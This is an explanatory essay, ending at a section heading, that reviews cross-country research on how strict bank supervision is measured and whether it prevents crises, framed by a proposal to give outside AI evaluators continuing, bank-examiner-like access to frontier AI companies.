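# What cross-country evidence on strict bank supervision implies for strict AI safety regimes

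## What is strict bank supervision, and how is it measured?

Bank supervision is the continuing examination of banks by public officials who can demand changes. Nearly every government does it, some far more strictly than others, and since 1999 economists have used those differences to study whether strict supervision prevents banking crises and what its downsides are. This research gained a new use in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies building the most capable AI models give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. He cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as the precedent. A month later Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Whether the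 banking research supports the idea depends a good deal on what the researchers counted as strict.

### Why governments supervise banks

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any moment and lends the money out for years. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans, funded by $92 million of deposits and $8 million from its owners. The owners' $8 million is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses first. If depositors withdraw $30 million in a week, the bank has to sell loans quickly to buyers who cannot check them. If those buyers pay 75 cents on the dollar, the bank must sell $40 million of loans to raise the cash, which leaves $60 million in loans against $62 million in deposits. The bank is now insolvent, although all its borrowers were paying on time. Each depositor can foresee this and does best to withdraw before the others, so a run can bring down a sound bank. Depositors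 elsewhere know just as little about their own banks' loans and may start withdrawing too.

Deposit insurance guarantees that depositors get their money back if the bank fails, which removes their reason to run. The United States adopted a national scheme in 1934. Only six countries followed in the next thirty years, but about seventy schemes existed worldwide by the end of 2000 (Barth, Caprio and Levine, 2002, *Bank Regulation and Supervision*). By the end of 2016, at least 115 countries had one (Anginer, Bertay and colleagues, 2019, *Bank Regulation and Supervision Ten Years after the Global Financial Crisis*).

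The guarantee creates moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when someone else bears the losses. Suppose the same bank moves its money into a gamble with an even chance of gaining or losing $20 million. The gamble earns nothing on average, but the owners come out $6 million ahead on average, because they either gain $20 million or lose their $8 million, and the insurer covers the other $12 million. The depositors have no reason to object, since their money is safe either way. If the owners had $20 million of their own in the bank, they would bear the whole loss and would gain nothing on average. This is the basic argument for a capital requirement, a minimum share of funding that must come from owners.

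The case for having public officials monitor banks is that monitoring a bank takes time and money, each small depositor would rather leave it to others, and insured depositors have little reason to do it. Barth and his co-authors weigh this against an older suspicion of government. Officials may use their power over banks to reward friends, attract campaign donations or collect bribes, in which case giving them more power makes banking worse. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger, so the three economists compared countries.

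### What supervisors do

Regulation is the written rules. Supervision is what officials do with a particular bank, week after week, partly to enforce those rules and partly to catch trouble that no rule anticipated. In *Evolving Bank Supervision* (2024), Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US agency that supervises national banks, compared regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving. Examiners read files, question managers, test controls and go back to see whether the bank fixed what they found. At the OCC they can train for five years or more before they qualify, and the officials who lead the teams at large banks have on average 29 years at the agency. Teams of specialists in a single risk, such as cyberattacks or a shortage of cash, also compare banks with one another. Agencies had such teams before 2008 but gave them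 more standing and influence after that year's crisis, which had shown that one resident team could not understand a global bank on its own.

Most of this work is confidential, and most of it ends in conversation. Behind the conversation stands the authority to escalate. The steps run roughly as follows, though a supervisor facing a bank in free fall will skip most of them:

1. Examiners tell managers or the board in private what is wrong and expect a plan to fix it. In the United States the standard form is a "matter requiring attention".
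2. They lower the bank's confidential rating. US agencies score capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, hence the name CAMELS.
3. The agency issues a formal order, with penalties if the bank breaks it.
4. The agency makes the bank set money aside for expected losses, or stops it from paying dividends and bonuses.
5. It limits the bank's growth or orders it out of a line of business.
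6. It removes managers or directors.
7. It suspends the owners' rights, declares the bank insolvent and closes it or hands it to someone else.

Julie Andersen Hill, a bank-law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that examiners work on the premises of large US banks and can stop an activity, cap growth, force a change of management and, in the extreme case, shut the bank. Her remarks come from a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

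### Four things "strict" can mean

People who call a country's bank supervision strict may mean different things. They may mean that the law gives officials broad powers to take most of the steps above, or that examiners visit often and look closely, which depends more on staff, time and temperament than on law. They may also mean that capital requirements are high, or that there are tight limits on who can open a bank and what a bank can do. In 1999, for example, Australia, Germany, India and Zambia let banks trade and underwrite securities without restriction, while China, Cambodia and Vietnam prohibited it.

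Regulators usually set capital requirements as a share of risk-weighted assets. An asset's risk weight determines how much capital a bank must hold against it. In 1988, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed on the first international accord on bank capital, which gave an ordinary business loan a weight of 100% and a home mortgage 50%. With a minimum requirement of 8%, a bank needed $8 of capital for a $100 business loan and $4 for a $100 mortgage.

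The four kinds of strictness mostly do not go together in the data that Barth and colleagues collected, so a finding about one cannot be assumed to hold for the others. On a scale where 1 means that two measures rise in lockstep and 0 means no linear relation, the breadth of supervisors' legal powers correlates at 0.01 with the paperwork for a new banking licence, at −0.05 with limits on banks' activities and at −0.19 with strict capital rules. None of these differs reliably from zero. The clearest correlation is negative (−0.47), as countries that turned down more licence applications tended to have looser capital rules. Barth and colleagues had also expected governments with generous deposit insurance to give their supervisors broad powers, to offset the moral hazard, but found no significant evidence of this.

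### The World Bank survey

Nearly all the cross-country work rests on a questionnaire that the World Bank funded and that Barth, Caprio and Levine designed. They first surveyed the banking authorities of 107 countries, and most of the answers describe 1999. Further rounds came in 2003, 2007 and 2011–12. World Bank staff completed a fifth in 2019, which has 361 questions and covers 160 jurisdictions, with answers that run up to 2016.

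The central measure, official supervisory power, is a set of fourteen yes-or-no questions about what the authorities may legally do. They fall into groups:

- Three concern auditors: whether the supervisor may meet a bank's outside auditors without the bank's approval, whether auditors must report suspected fraud by managers or directors, and whether the supervisor can take a negligent auditor to court.
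- Two concern the supervisor's view and reach inside the bank: whether it sees commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet, and whether it can force a change in the bank's internal organisation.
- Four concern money: whether it can order provisions against losses, and whether it can suspend dividends, bonuses and management fees.
- Five concern control: whether it can declare a bank insolvent over the shareholders' objections, suspend ownership rights, and, in a restructuring, override shareholders, replace managers and replace directors.

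A separate index measures private monitoring, the checks that auditors, rating agencies, creditors and investors make on banks. A country earns points for requiring an audit by a licensed auditor, for having international ratings on all ten of its largest banks, and for having no deposit insurance, since uninsured depositors have a reason to monitor their banks. It also earns points if banks must publish consolidated accounts, leave unpaid interest on bad loans out of their income, and hold directors liable for false information. The remaining points are for public disclosure of off-balance-sheet items and risk management, and for letting subordinated debt count as capital. Holders of this debt are paid late if a bank fails, so they also have a reason to monitor it.

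Researchers can combine the answers into one number in two ways. The simpler way is to add up the yeses, which gives the right to meet an auditor the same weight as the right to declare a bank insolvent. The other is to use the first principal component, the weighted sum of the answers that varies most from country to country. Its weights are calculated from the data, so questions whose answers tend to move together get large weights and questions whose answers are unrelated to the rest get small ones.

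Two invented countries show the difference, with an index of only three questions.

| | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| May the supervisor meet auditors without the bank's approval? | Yes | No |
| May it suspend dividends? | Yes | Yes |
| May it remove managers? | No | Yes |
| Index by adding | 2 | 2 |
| Index by first principal component | 0.00 | 1.15 |

Adding up the answers gives Arden and Belmar the same score. For the other index, if the two countries belong to a large sample in which half the countries answer yes to each question, a yes becomes +1 and a no becomes −1. If power over dividends and power over managers have a correlation of 0.5, and the auditor question is unrelated to both, the weights are 0.71 for dividends, 0.71 for managers and zero for auditors. Arden gets 0.71 − 0.71 = 0. Belmar gets 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, and dividing by the component's standard deviation, 1.22, gives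 1.15.

So Belmar is now well ahead, for a reason unrelated to which powers keep banks safe. A high weight means that an answer is typical of a pattern. Access to auditors could easily be the power that catches fraud, and the method would still ignore it. Barth and his co-authors report the principal-component version and say that adding up the answers led them to the same conclusions. That is reassuring for their paper, but not for every later use of the data.

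Some of the narrower indexes depend even more on how their designers built them. The index of prompt corrective power, for example, combines six powers, including the power to suspend dividends, then multiplies the result by one if the law sets levels of capital loss that trigger automatic action and by zero if it does not. A country whose supervisors hold all six powers but may choose when to act scores zero. This makes sense as a guard against forbearance, a supervisor's choice to leave a known problem alone, but a low score does not necessarily mean a weak supervisor. The capital index covers what counts as capital and how banks must calculate it, but not how high the minimum requirement is.

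### Powers on paper and powers in use

A yes in the survey means that the law gives supervisors a power, which they may never have used. They may have too few staff to know when to use it, or a minister may be able to dismiss them if they try. In some countries a banker can sue them personally. Barth and his co-authors knew this and scored political independence and legal protection separately, along with supervisors' average years of service. But the power index has no question on how often examiners come or what they do on a visit, so it barely measures the second meaning of strictness, frequent and intrusive examination.

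Officials answer the survey about their own agencies, and they make mistakes even on points of law. In the first round, the researchers had to reconcile conflicting answers from different officials of the same country. In the fifth, World Bank staff looked for contradictions and asked the agencies about them. For example, a respondent might say that a set of capital rules was in force between 2011 and 2016 but give 2018 as the year of adoption. These checks catch inconsistent answers but do little about an official who makes a weak agency look strong.

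One remedy is to use grades from outside assessors. The Basel Committee publishes Core Principles for effective supervision, and teams from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank visit countries and grade them on each principle as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. Researchers convert the grades to numbers. The assessors consider what supervisors do as well as what the law permits, so this measure is closer to practice than the survey. But it has more gaps, because years pass between a country's assessments and governments can keep the results private. The Committee has also rewritten the principles several times since 1997, so a "largely compliant" grade from one decade is not quite equivalent to the same grade from another.

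The other remedy is to count what supervisors do, such as on-site examinations per year, days on the premises, formal orders and fines. These counts measure behaviour, but they are hard to interpret, because a supervisor who issues many orders may be strict or may just have many bad banks. They are also hard to obtain. Anginer and colleagues found that only 41% of high-income OECD countries required supervisors to publish formal enforcement actions.

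Researchers also need a measure of failure. The early studies used a list by Gerard Caprio and Daniela Klingebiel of the World Bank of episodes in which a banking system had lost much or all of its capital. The list relied heavily on the judgement of people who knew the country. Barth and his co-authors reduced it to a yes or no for each country, according to whether it had a major crisis in the late 1980s or the 1990s. Many of those crises came before the rules that the 1999 survey recorded. Later work mostly uses a database that the economists Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia built at the IMF. It counts a crisis only if there was both visible distress, such as runs, heavy losses or liquidations, and large-scale government intervention. A country is therefore more likely to be included if its government rescues its banks than if it lets them shrink quietly. By the database's dates, roughly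 one country in six in the World Bank sample had a systemic crisis between 2007 and 2009.

### What changed after 2008

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 led to years of rule-writing, and the fifth survey gives the best before-and-after comparison, between 2010 and 2016. Capital rose most, with banks' average regulatory capital in high-income OECD countries increasing from 14.6% to 18.7% of risk-weighted assets. The ratio barely changed in developing countries, many of which had started higher.

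Part of that increase came from the denominator, risk-weighted assets. A bank with $8 of capital and $60 of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 13.3%. If it reduces its risk-weighted assets to $50, by moving into assets with lower weights or calculating the weights more leniently, the ratio rises to 16% with no new capital. Anginer and colleagues found that risk-weighted assets fell relative to total assets, especially at the largest banks, and that the ratio of capital to total assets improved much less. More countries also let banks count weaker instruments, such as subordinated debt, in the top category of capital. Countries that had been through the crisis loosened this definition more than the others did.

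The evidence that supervision itself became stricter is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. More supervisors gained the power to cut senior managers' pay, but the change was statistically significant only in Europe and Central Asia, and the share that could suspend dividends fell in developing countries. The number of supervisors did not grow faster where banks' assets grew faster. In high-income OECD countries, supervisors received less on-the-job training and fewer had ten years' experience, though more supervisors in developing countries held advanced degrees. The staffing figures for rich countries may be somewhat too low, because the European Central Bank took over part of the work in the euro area in 2014 and hired people away from national agencies. Among countries that answered both survey rounds, the number with deposit insurance rose from 86 to 104, and the insurance became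 more generous in many places, which gives depositors less reason to monitor their banks.

The United States has since reversed direction. In June 2026 the federal agencies' joint council proposed to reshape the CAMELS ratings. *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good* (Campbell, 2026) describes the proposal as part of a sea change in supervision. On 27 August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited reviews of banks' past conduct (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The same standards restrict warnings and enforcement actions over process and documentation alone (Law360, *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). A September rule made nearly 200 more banks eligible for an on-site examination every 18 months instead of every 12 (Law360,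 *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*). On 28 September, the same month as Amodei's essay, the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, said he was capping the number of days examiners may spend at a bank (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*).

Law360 reported in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* that the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has asked the agencies to drop the new limits on examiners' criticism of banks, warning that they could hamper oversight of AI-enabled risks. The changes are large for a bank. Examiners make fewer and shorter visits, and they must meet a higher standard before putting a complaint in writing. None of the fourteen questions in the official supervisory power index covers these changes, so the United States would score the same before and after them.

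## Did countries with stricter supervision have fewer banking crises?

An index of supervisors' legal powers could stay flat while examiners cut back their visits and still predict banking crises, as long as countries that grant broad powers also tend to use them. Barth and colleagues first checked this across countries in the 2002 paper that introduced the survey indexes, published in a journal in 2004, and found no reliable link between supervisors' legal powers and crises. Most later researchers, using other measures and other crises, have not found one either. The main exception is a study that counts sanctions instead of powers. The evidence is too thin to conclude that strict supervision does not work, because with so few countries and crises, researchers would usually miss even a large benefit.

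### The first test

The three economists' crisis analysis covers 40 to 52 countries, depending on which measures they include. It excludes countries with fewer than a million people and those without the necessary survey answers.

Each country's outcome is a yes or no, so the analysis uses logit regressions, which estimate how much the odds of a crisis change when one measure rises and the others stay the same. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 30% risk means odds of 0.43. Besides the indexes, the regressions include the share of banking assets that the government owns and the average inflation rate over the five years before the crisis (1993 to 1997 for countries that had none). Inflation is included because an unstable economy can make banks fail whatever their supervisors do.

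The table shows the estimates as changes in odds. Except for deposit insurance, where a step up is one point on the index, a step up is one standard deviation, roughly the distance between an average country and one stricter than five in six countries. The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none, and by convention a result is significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The first five rows come from one regression on 52 countries and the last from another on 43.

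| One step up in | Change in the odds of a crisis | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Official supervisory power | −24% | 0.39 |
| Strictness of capital rules | −23% | 0.47 |
| Paperwork for a new licence | −17% | 0.50 |
| Private monitoring | +48% | 0.43 |
| Limits on banks' activities | +88% | 0.07 |
| Generosity of deposit insurance | +105% | below 0.001 |

A 24% cut in the odds would take a country from a 30% risk of a crisis to about 25%. The estimate for official power therefore suggests that supervision helps, but an estimate of this size could easily arise by chance. Barth and colleagues ran nine versions of the regression, eight of which include the power index. The estimate is negative in all eight, with p-values from 0.22 to 0.60. These eight versions use mostly the same countries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were independent.

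They also tested how independent the supervisory agency is, how long its staff have served, how much discretion it has to let violations pass, how soon banks must classify an unpaid loan as bad, and how much they must set aside for it. None of these had a significant link to crises. One measure that did was an index that gives a country points for having explicit guidelines on spreading risk and for letting its banks lend abroad. Higher scores went with fewer crises in all but the nine largest economies. This makes sense for a small country, where banks that lend only at home all depend on the same few industries.

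The link between tighter limits on bank activities and more crises is weaker than summaries of the paper tend to suggest. It just misses significance in the full sample. In the 46 countries with data on stock market trading it is clearly significant (p = 0.016), but the p-value rises to 0.17 when deposit insurance is added to the regression. The paper's explanation for the link is that banks with income from securities or insurance can fall back on it when loans go bad. The paper also checks whether governments had imposed the limits in response to crises. Most crisis countries had not changed their limits, and nearly all of those that did had loosened them after the crisis, so the 1999 answers if anything understate how tight the limits were beforehand. However, countries with tighter limits did not have more bad loans, which is odd if the limits were making banks fragile.

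The paper's strongest result on crises is that countries with more generous deposit insurance were more likely to have one. Its index of generosity includes how much of a deposit is covered, whether depositors bear part of the loss, and who funds and runs the scheme. One extra point on the index went with about double the odds of a crisis, and the link held when the controls were changed. Mexico's scheme scored 3.9, which is very generous. With an average scheme, which scores zero, Mexico's probability of a crisis would have been 12 percentage points lower. The paper gives this as an illustration, not a forecast of what a reform would do. The economists Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache had already found, with annual data, that generous insurance predicts later crises. That makes it harder to argue that governments only became generous once their banks were in trouble.

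Countries with generous deposit insurance are usually advised to supervise their banks more strictly. Barth and colleagues tested whether stronger supervisory powers or stricter capital rules weaken the link between generous insurance and banking crises, and found no detectable effect of either (p = 0.84 and 0.60). The rule of law did seem to weaken the link, but they estimated that it would disappear only at a score of 7.4, and the scale stops at 6. Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another takes far more data than a simple comparison, and this test covered 43 countries. Its failure to find a benefit from strict supervision therefore deserves less weight than the finding that generous insurance is linked to crises.

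### More lending, but no fewer crises

The same paper also has results on how well banking systems serve the economy, measured mainly by bank development (bank credit to the private sector as a share of GDP), which economists have linked to later growth. These results are more precise than the ones on crises because bank development is a number instead of a yes or no, and 75 countries had the data.

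A one-step increase on the private monitoring index was associated with more credit, by about 9% of GDP. For Bangladesh, where credit stood at 28% of GDP, that would be an increase of about a third. Banks in countries with more private monitoring also had fewer bad loans and a narrower gap between what they earned on loans and what they paid for funds. Official supervisory power had no significant link to any of these. Tighter limits on banks' activities were associated with less credit. Egypt had tight limits and credit of 49% of GDP, and the estimate implies that loosening those limits to the average would be associated with a rise to 63%, about the level in Italy.

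The effect of supervisors' official power seems to depend on political openness, which Barth and colleagues measured by how free the press and broadcasters were from state control. Korea scored about zero. In their estimates, one step up in power there would go with a fall in credit of 9% of GDP, enough to take Korea most of the way from its actual 73% to Chile's 63%. France scored 2.7, and each point of openness adds about 6, so the same step would go with a rise of 7% of GDP (−9 + 2.7 × 6 ≈ 7). Barth and colleagues took this as a reason for caution about international efforts to strengthen bank supervisors in developing countries.

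A country may write different rules because its banking system is large, so the rules could be a result of the system's size rather than a cause. To address this, the study used instrumental variables, which are factors meant to influence a country's rules but affect its banks in no other way. The factors were the religious make-up of the population, distance from the equator and the origin of the legal system, and the analysis used only the differences in rules that they explain. Private monitoring still went with more credit and activity limits with less, and official power still had no significant link to credit (p = 0.15).

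It is hard to have much confidence in these instruments, because a tropical country may have little bank credit for reasons unrelated to its bank rules, including poverty, weak courts and a history of colonial rule. The instruments passed a standard statistical check for this, but the authors acknowledge that the check is weak. They also used instruments only for bank development, so the crisis results are plain correlations.

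Summaries of the paper often don't separate the two sets of results. Even the abstract says that policies based on disclosure and private monitoring "work best to promote bank development, performance and stability". But the paper's crisis regressions show no significant link between private monitoring and crises, and the 52-country estimate associates more private monitoring with more crises. The body of the paper calls this a puzzle.

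Barth, Caprio and Levine's 2007 paper, *Reassessing the Rationale and Practice of Bank Regulation and Supervision*, summarises their 2006 book, which drew on a larger version of the survey covering 152 countries. They found that private monitoring improved every outcome they examined except stability. Stability was associated with looser limits on banks' activities, less generous deposit insurance and more diversification. Strict capital requirements did not improve any outcome they measured. Strong supervisory powers worsened outcomes except in countries with very good political institutions, of which they counted only about ten.

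That last finding has long been cited in policy debates. The harm the study found was less bank credit and more corruption in lending. It reported that stability did not improve, not that it worsened. The loss of credit also faded once the study accounted for other features of supervision, and it described the evidence that supervisory powers help in the best-governed countries as not strong. The study argues that credit matters for preventing crises too, because a banking system that does not support development invites special government lending schemes that end up destabilising it, as happened in many poor countries in the 1960s and 1970s.

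### Tests on individual banks

Since crises are rare, later researchers mostly turned to the risk of individual banks, which they can measure every year. The usual measure is the Z-score, which is higher for safer banks. To calculate it, researchers add a bank's return on assets to its ratio of capital to assets and divide the total by the standard deviation of its returns. A bank with a 1% return, 8% capital and a standard deviation of 1.5 points scores (1 + 8) / 1.5 = 6. Its return would have to fall six standard deviations below normal to wipe out its capital.

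*Basel Core Principles and bank soundness* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2011) replaced the survey with the grades that outside assessors give countries for complying with the Basel Committee's principles. Across more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries, it found no robust link between a country's grades, overall or by component, and its banks' Z-scores. The grades also had no link to a Z-score for the whole banking system.

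The absence of a link is a bit more informative here because the grades reflect practice as well as law. But the grades may be unreliable. Barth and colleagues pointed out that by 2005 sub-Saharan Africa was among the highest-scoring regions, which they thought highly implausible given how little money its supervisory agencies had. They suspected political influence, since the assessments go through a political clearance process and IMF and World Bank staff had suggested that some rich countries were sympathetic to appeals from their former colonies. If the grades are that noisy, we would expect a weak link between grades and bank risk even if good supervision makes banks much safer.

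Luc Laeven and Ross Levine, who helped design the survey, looked at who owns the banks. An early draft, *Corporate Governance, Regulation, and Bank Risk Taking* (Laeven and Levine 2006), reported that neither capital requirements nor official supervisory oversight affected how much risk banks took. *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking* (Laeven and Levine 2008) reported a quite different result on capital. It used data on up to 296 large listed banks in 48 countries and let the effect of each rule depend on how much of the bank its largest shareholder owned.

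Capital rules one standard deviation stricter were associated with 0.3 standard deviations less risk in a bank with no large shareholder, but 0.2 standard deviations more in a bank where one shareholder had a 50% stake. The proposed explanation is that stricter capital rules make a bank less rewarding to own, and an owner with enough control can compensate by making riskier investments. A hired manager has less reason to do so, because their job and skills depend on that particular bank. In the bank with the 50% owner, limits on activities one standard deviation tighter were associated with 0.4 standard deviations more risk, and deposit insurance was associated with about one standard deviation more. Neither was significantly associated with risk in the bank without a large shareholder.

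Ownership varies a lot between countries. More than 90% of the large banks in the American, Canadian and Irish samples had no large shareholder, while in 22 of the 48 countries every sampled bank had one. A researcher who averages over all banks could therefore find no effect of capital rules because opposite effects at the two kinds of bank cancel out. The 2008 version tested only capital rules, activity limits and deposit insurance, so a similar cancellation could still explain the 2006 result on official oversight.

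In *Supervisory effectiveness and bank risk*, Delis and Staikouras (2010) counted supervisors' actions, which the survey cannot do. They used the annual reports of supervisory agencies in 17 countries, including the United States, Germany, Russia, Korea and Greece, to record the number of on-site examinations and sanctions per bank in each year from 1998 to 2008. This gave them at most 159 country-years of data on examinations and 155 on sanctions, which they matched with the Z-scores and bad loans of individual banks.

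One study found that a higher number of sanctions was associated with steadily and significantly lower bank risk. It found no straight-line relation between examinations and risk, but when the analysis allowed for a curve, risk rose with the number of examinations up to a threshold and fell beyond it. The study's explanation is that a bank examined only occasionally may take the visit as a sign of a lax supervisor or as official approval of its strategy, while frequent visits warn it that sanctions may follow. Another possible explanation is that supervisors send more examiners where banks are in trouble, which would produce the rising part of the curve even if examinations had no effect on banks.

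Because bank risk affects supervision as well as the reverse, Delis and Staikouras tried to isolate the effect of supervision on risk. They used data from two years earlier and, as an instrument, changes in a country's score on an index of financial freedom. They report that the instrument is not correlated with bank risk. But a government that frees up its financial sector also changes what banks may do, so changes in financial freedom may affect risk in ways other than through supervision.

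Most of the sanctions also had little to do with solvency. In the three countries that give the legal grounds, the share concerning banks' safety and soundness was 32% in Australia, 30% in Luxembourg and 19% in the United States. The rest covered things like consumer protection. The paper argues that any sanction disciplines a bank, which may be right. Another possible explanation is that countries whose agencies issue and publish many sanctions have better-run governments in general. Even so, the paper provides the most direct cross-country evidence that supervisors' actions make banks safer, and it is consistent with the view that powers matter only when they are used. In its data, disclosure rules were also associated with lower risk, especially alongside active supervision, while capital rules affected only banks close to the minimum.

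### The 2007–2009 crisis and the work since

The global financial crisis let researchers compare survey answers with a wave of later crises, which the first study could not do. Martin Čihák and colleagues at the World Bank found that countries that had a crisis had looser definitions of capital, laxer rules on bad loans, weaker incentives for private monitoring and fewer limits on what banks could do than countries that did not. The finance scholars Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz found that differences in regulation between countries mostly did not matter for how large banks performed on the stock market during the crisis, except that banks from countries with tighter limits on activities did better.

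Both findings on activity limits conflict with the result from the 1990s, plausibly because the crises were of different kinds. Many in the 1980s and 1990s hit poorer countries, where banks restricted to lending had no other source of income. The 2007 crisis began in rich countries with banks that had moved into complex securities. Whatever the reason, a policy that looks harmful in one wave of crises and helpful in the next is a poor basis for a general rule, and any other result from a single wave could also reverse.

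*Do bank regulation and supervision matter?* (Lee and Lu, 2015) covered 1999 to 2011, with 482 observations from 53 countries. It examined how changes in a country's rules related to changes in its banks, rather than comparing countries at one moment. This removes the effect of fixed country traits, such as legal tradition or latitude. Stricter capital rules were associated with fewer bad loans but also wider interest margins, meaning borrowers paid more or depositors earned less. More private monitoring was associated with more credit. Stricter entry requirements and looser limits on banks' activities were associated with fewer bad loans.

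Basel II, the successor to the Basel Committee's 1988 accord, has three pillars: capital requirements, review by official supervisors, and market discipline through disclosure. Lee and Lu tested measures of all three and concluded that the evidence supports capital requirements and market discipline. Their result for capital fits with the first study, in which stricter capital rules also went with fewer bad loans, though not reliably with fewer crises. Anginer and colleagues found that banks took less risk where the rules counted only high-quality capital. The difference was largest for big banks, which have more freedom to choose among capital instruments and to calculate their own risk weights.

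Recent work has focused less on whether legal powers matter and more on whether supervisors use them. *A comparative review of worldwide on-site banking supervision trends* (Santoni, Rapalino and Nesti, 2025) reports on an IMF working paper, *Good Supervision*, that drew on 60 international assessments from 2012 to June 2023. Among supervisory techniques, on-site inspection was the second-largest weakness in advanced economies, because agencies lacked staff and inspected too rarely. Most of these countries would score well on a list of legal powers. In *The quest for supervisory effectiveness*, a May 2026 speech from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, the speaker accepted that weak legal powers and unclear mandates sometimes prevent timely action. But the speaker said many of the critical obstacles lie in supervisors' ability and will to make judgements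 on matters that are rarely clear-cut.

The Basel Committee also published a long review of the research, Badev, Baztán Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness*. One of the co-authors writes in *BCBS published a literature review on supervisory effectiveness* that it covers 212 academic and policy publications, and that the reviewers would still like to know, among other things, how much each supervisory activity contributes relative to the others. So after more than twenty years, it is still unclear whether an agency with a fixed budget should spend it on more examinations, better analysis or tougher enforcement.

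### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose there are 100 countries, 50 with strict supervision and 50 without, and that strictness cuts the risk of a crisis in half, from 30% to 15%. That would be an enormous success for a public policy. On average, 15 of the lax countries and 7 or 8 of the strict ones will have a crisis. Chance will move these numbers around, and the standard error measures by how much. For the gap between the two groups it is

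√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 50) ≈ 0.082,

or 8.2 percentage points. The true gap of 15 points is therefore about 1.8 standard errors. A test at the 5% level requires 1.96, so a researcher will miss the effect about 55% of the time. In other words, a policy that prevents half of all crises would more often than not come out as "no significant link".

With 52 countries, the most that Barth and colleagues had for crises, the gap is only 1.3 standard errors, and the researcher misses it about three times in four. The study would need about 236 countries, more than exist, to have the 80% chance of detecting the gap that statisticians usually ask for. These figures assume that the two groups differ only in supervision. In practice the researcher also has to estimate the effects of inflation, deposit insurance and other factors from the same few crises, which makes the gap harder to detect.

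Small samples also distort significant results. With 100 countries, the observed gap must be at least 16 points to be statistically significant. The true gap is 15, so every significant estimate will overstate it. The large, clear estimates in this literature, such as the one for deposit insurance, are probably too large for the same reason, even if their direction is correct.

Studying individual banks adds less evidence about supervision than the number of banks suggests. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache studied 3,000 banks, but these operated under only 86 supervisory regimes, and a second bank in the same country adds little information about its supervisors. More years of data don't help much either if the laws barely change. The many crises of 2007–2009 were largely one event that spread across borders, so they don't count as dozens of separate tests.

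Uneven enforcement makes the effect of strict supervision even harder to detect. If only half of the 50 countries with strict laws in the 100-country example enforce them, the other 25 have the same 30% risk as the lax countries. The average risk in the group with strict laws is then 22.5%. The difference between the groups shrinks to 7.5 percentage points, and a researcher who can see only the laws will miss it about 86% of the time, even though enforcement still halves the risk.

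Capital rules are also hard to compare across countries. After 1988 most countries moved towards the same 8% minimum and similar definitions of capital, and when nearly every country has the same rule, comparing them cannot show what the rule does. The three economists suggested this might be why they found no benefit from capital requirements.

The order of events can also distort the comparison. Governments often tighten supervision because a crisis has just happened, and the first survey recorded the rules of 1999, after most of the crises studied had happened. Suppose that 100 strict countries have 15 crises and 100 lax countries have 30. If ten of the lax countries that had a crisis adopt strict laws before the survey, it will show 25 crises among 110 strict countries (22.7%) and 20 among 90 lax ones (22.2%). Strict supervision would look useless even though it halved the risk and only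 a third of the lax countries with crises changed their laws. If more of them had done so, it would look harmful.

Nobody knows how often this happened. For activity limits, Barth and colleagues collected the history and showed that any bias runs the other way. They reported no such check for supervisory power. Their estimates could also overstate the benefit of supervisory power, if well-governed countries both give their supervisors strong powers and avoid crises for other reasons. In that case, supervisory power would not have caused the small benefit they found.

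The p-value in the 52-country regression implies a standard error of about 0.31 on the estimate of −0.27, so the usual 95% range for one step up in supervisors' legal powers runs from a 59% cut in the odds of a crisis to a 41% increase. For a country with a 30% risk of a crisis, that step could leave the risk anywhere from 15% to 38%. A much larger effect, such as a drop from 30% to 5%, is hard to reconcile with the result. A sample of this size can reveal a large effect, as the result on deposit insurance suggests, and legal powers on their own probably do not have one that large. However, the range allows only for chance, and the order of events could shift all of it. It also applies only to powers on paper. The cross-country evidence on frequent and intrusive examination is essentially the 17-country study by Delis and Staikouras, which associated a small increase in visits with more risk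 and a large increase with less.

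## Does closer supervision make an individual bank safer?

Supervisors send examiners more often to the banks that worry them, which could explain Delis and Staikouras's puzzling result that banks examined slightly more often were riskier. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found this pattern in confidential records of more than 200,000 US bank examinations between 2000 and 2023. On average, an examination began 415 days after the previous one. In a bank's last year before failure, the gap was 177 days, and examiners stayed for 51 days instead of 31.

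Suppose a country has 900 sound banks, of which 1% fail, and 100 weak ones, of which 20% would fail if left alone. Examiners spend nearly all their time at the weak banks and halve their failure rate to 10%. A researcher comparing the two groups will find that closely examined banks fail ten times as often as the others, even though the examiners prevented ten failures. Adjusting for the banks' published accounts removes only part of this bias, because examiners also react to things the accounts leave out.

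*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses the Federal Reserve's records of how many hours its supervisors spent on each bank. In a plain regression, banks that received more hours had more bad loans, more volatile earnings and lower profits.

A natural experiment avoids this problem. Some event or rule changes supervision at certain banks for reasons unrelated to their condition, and researchers compare those banks with similar ones it did not affect. The comparison is reliable only if those reasons really were unrelated, so researchers devote much of these papers to defending that claim.

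### The supervisors who would not move to Dallas

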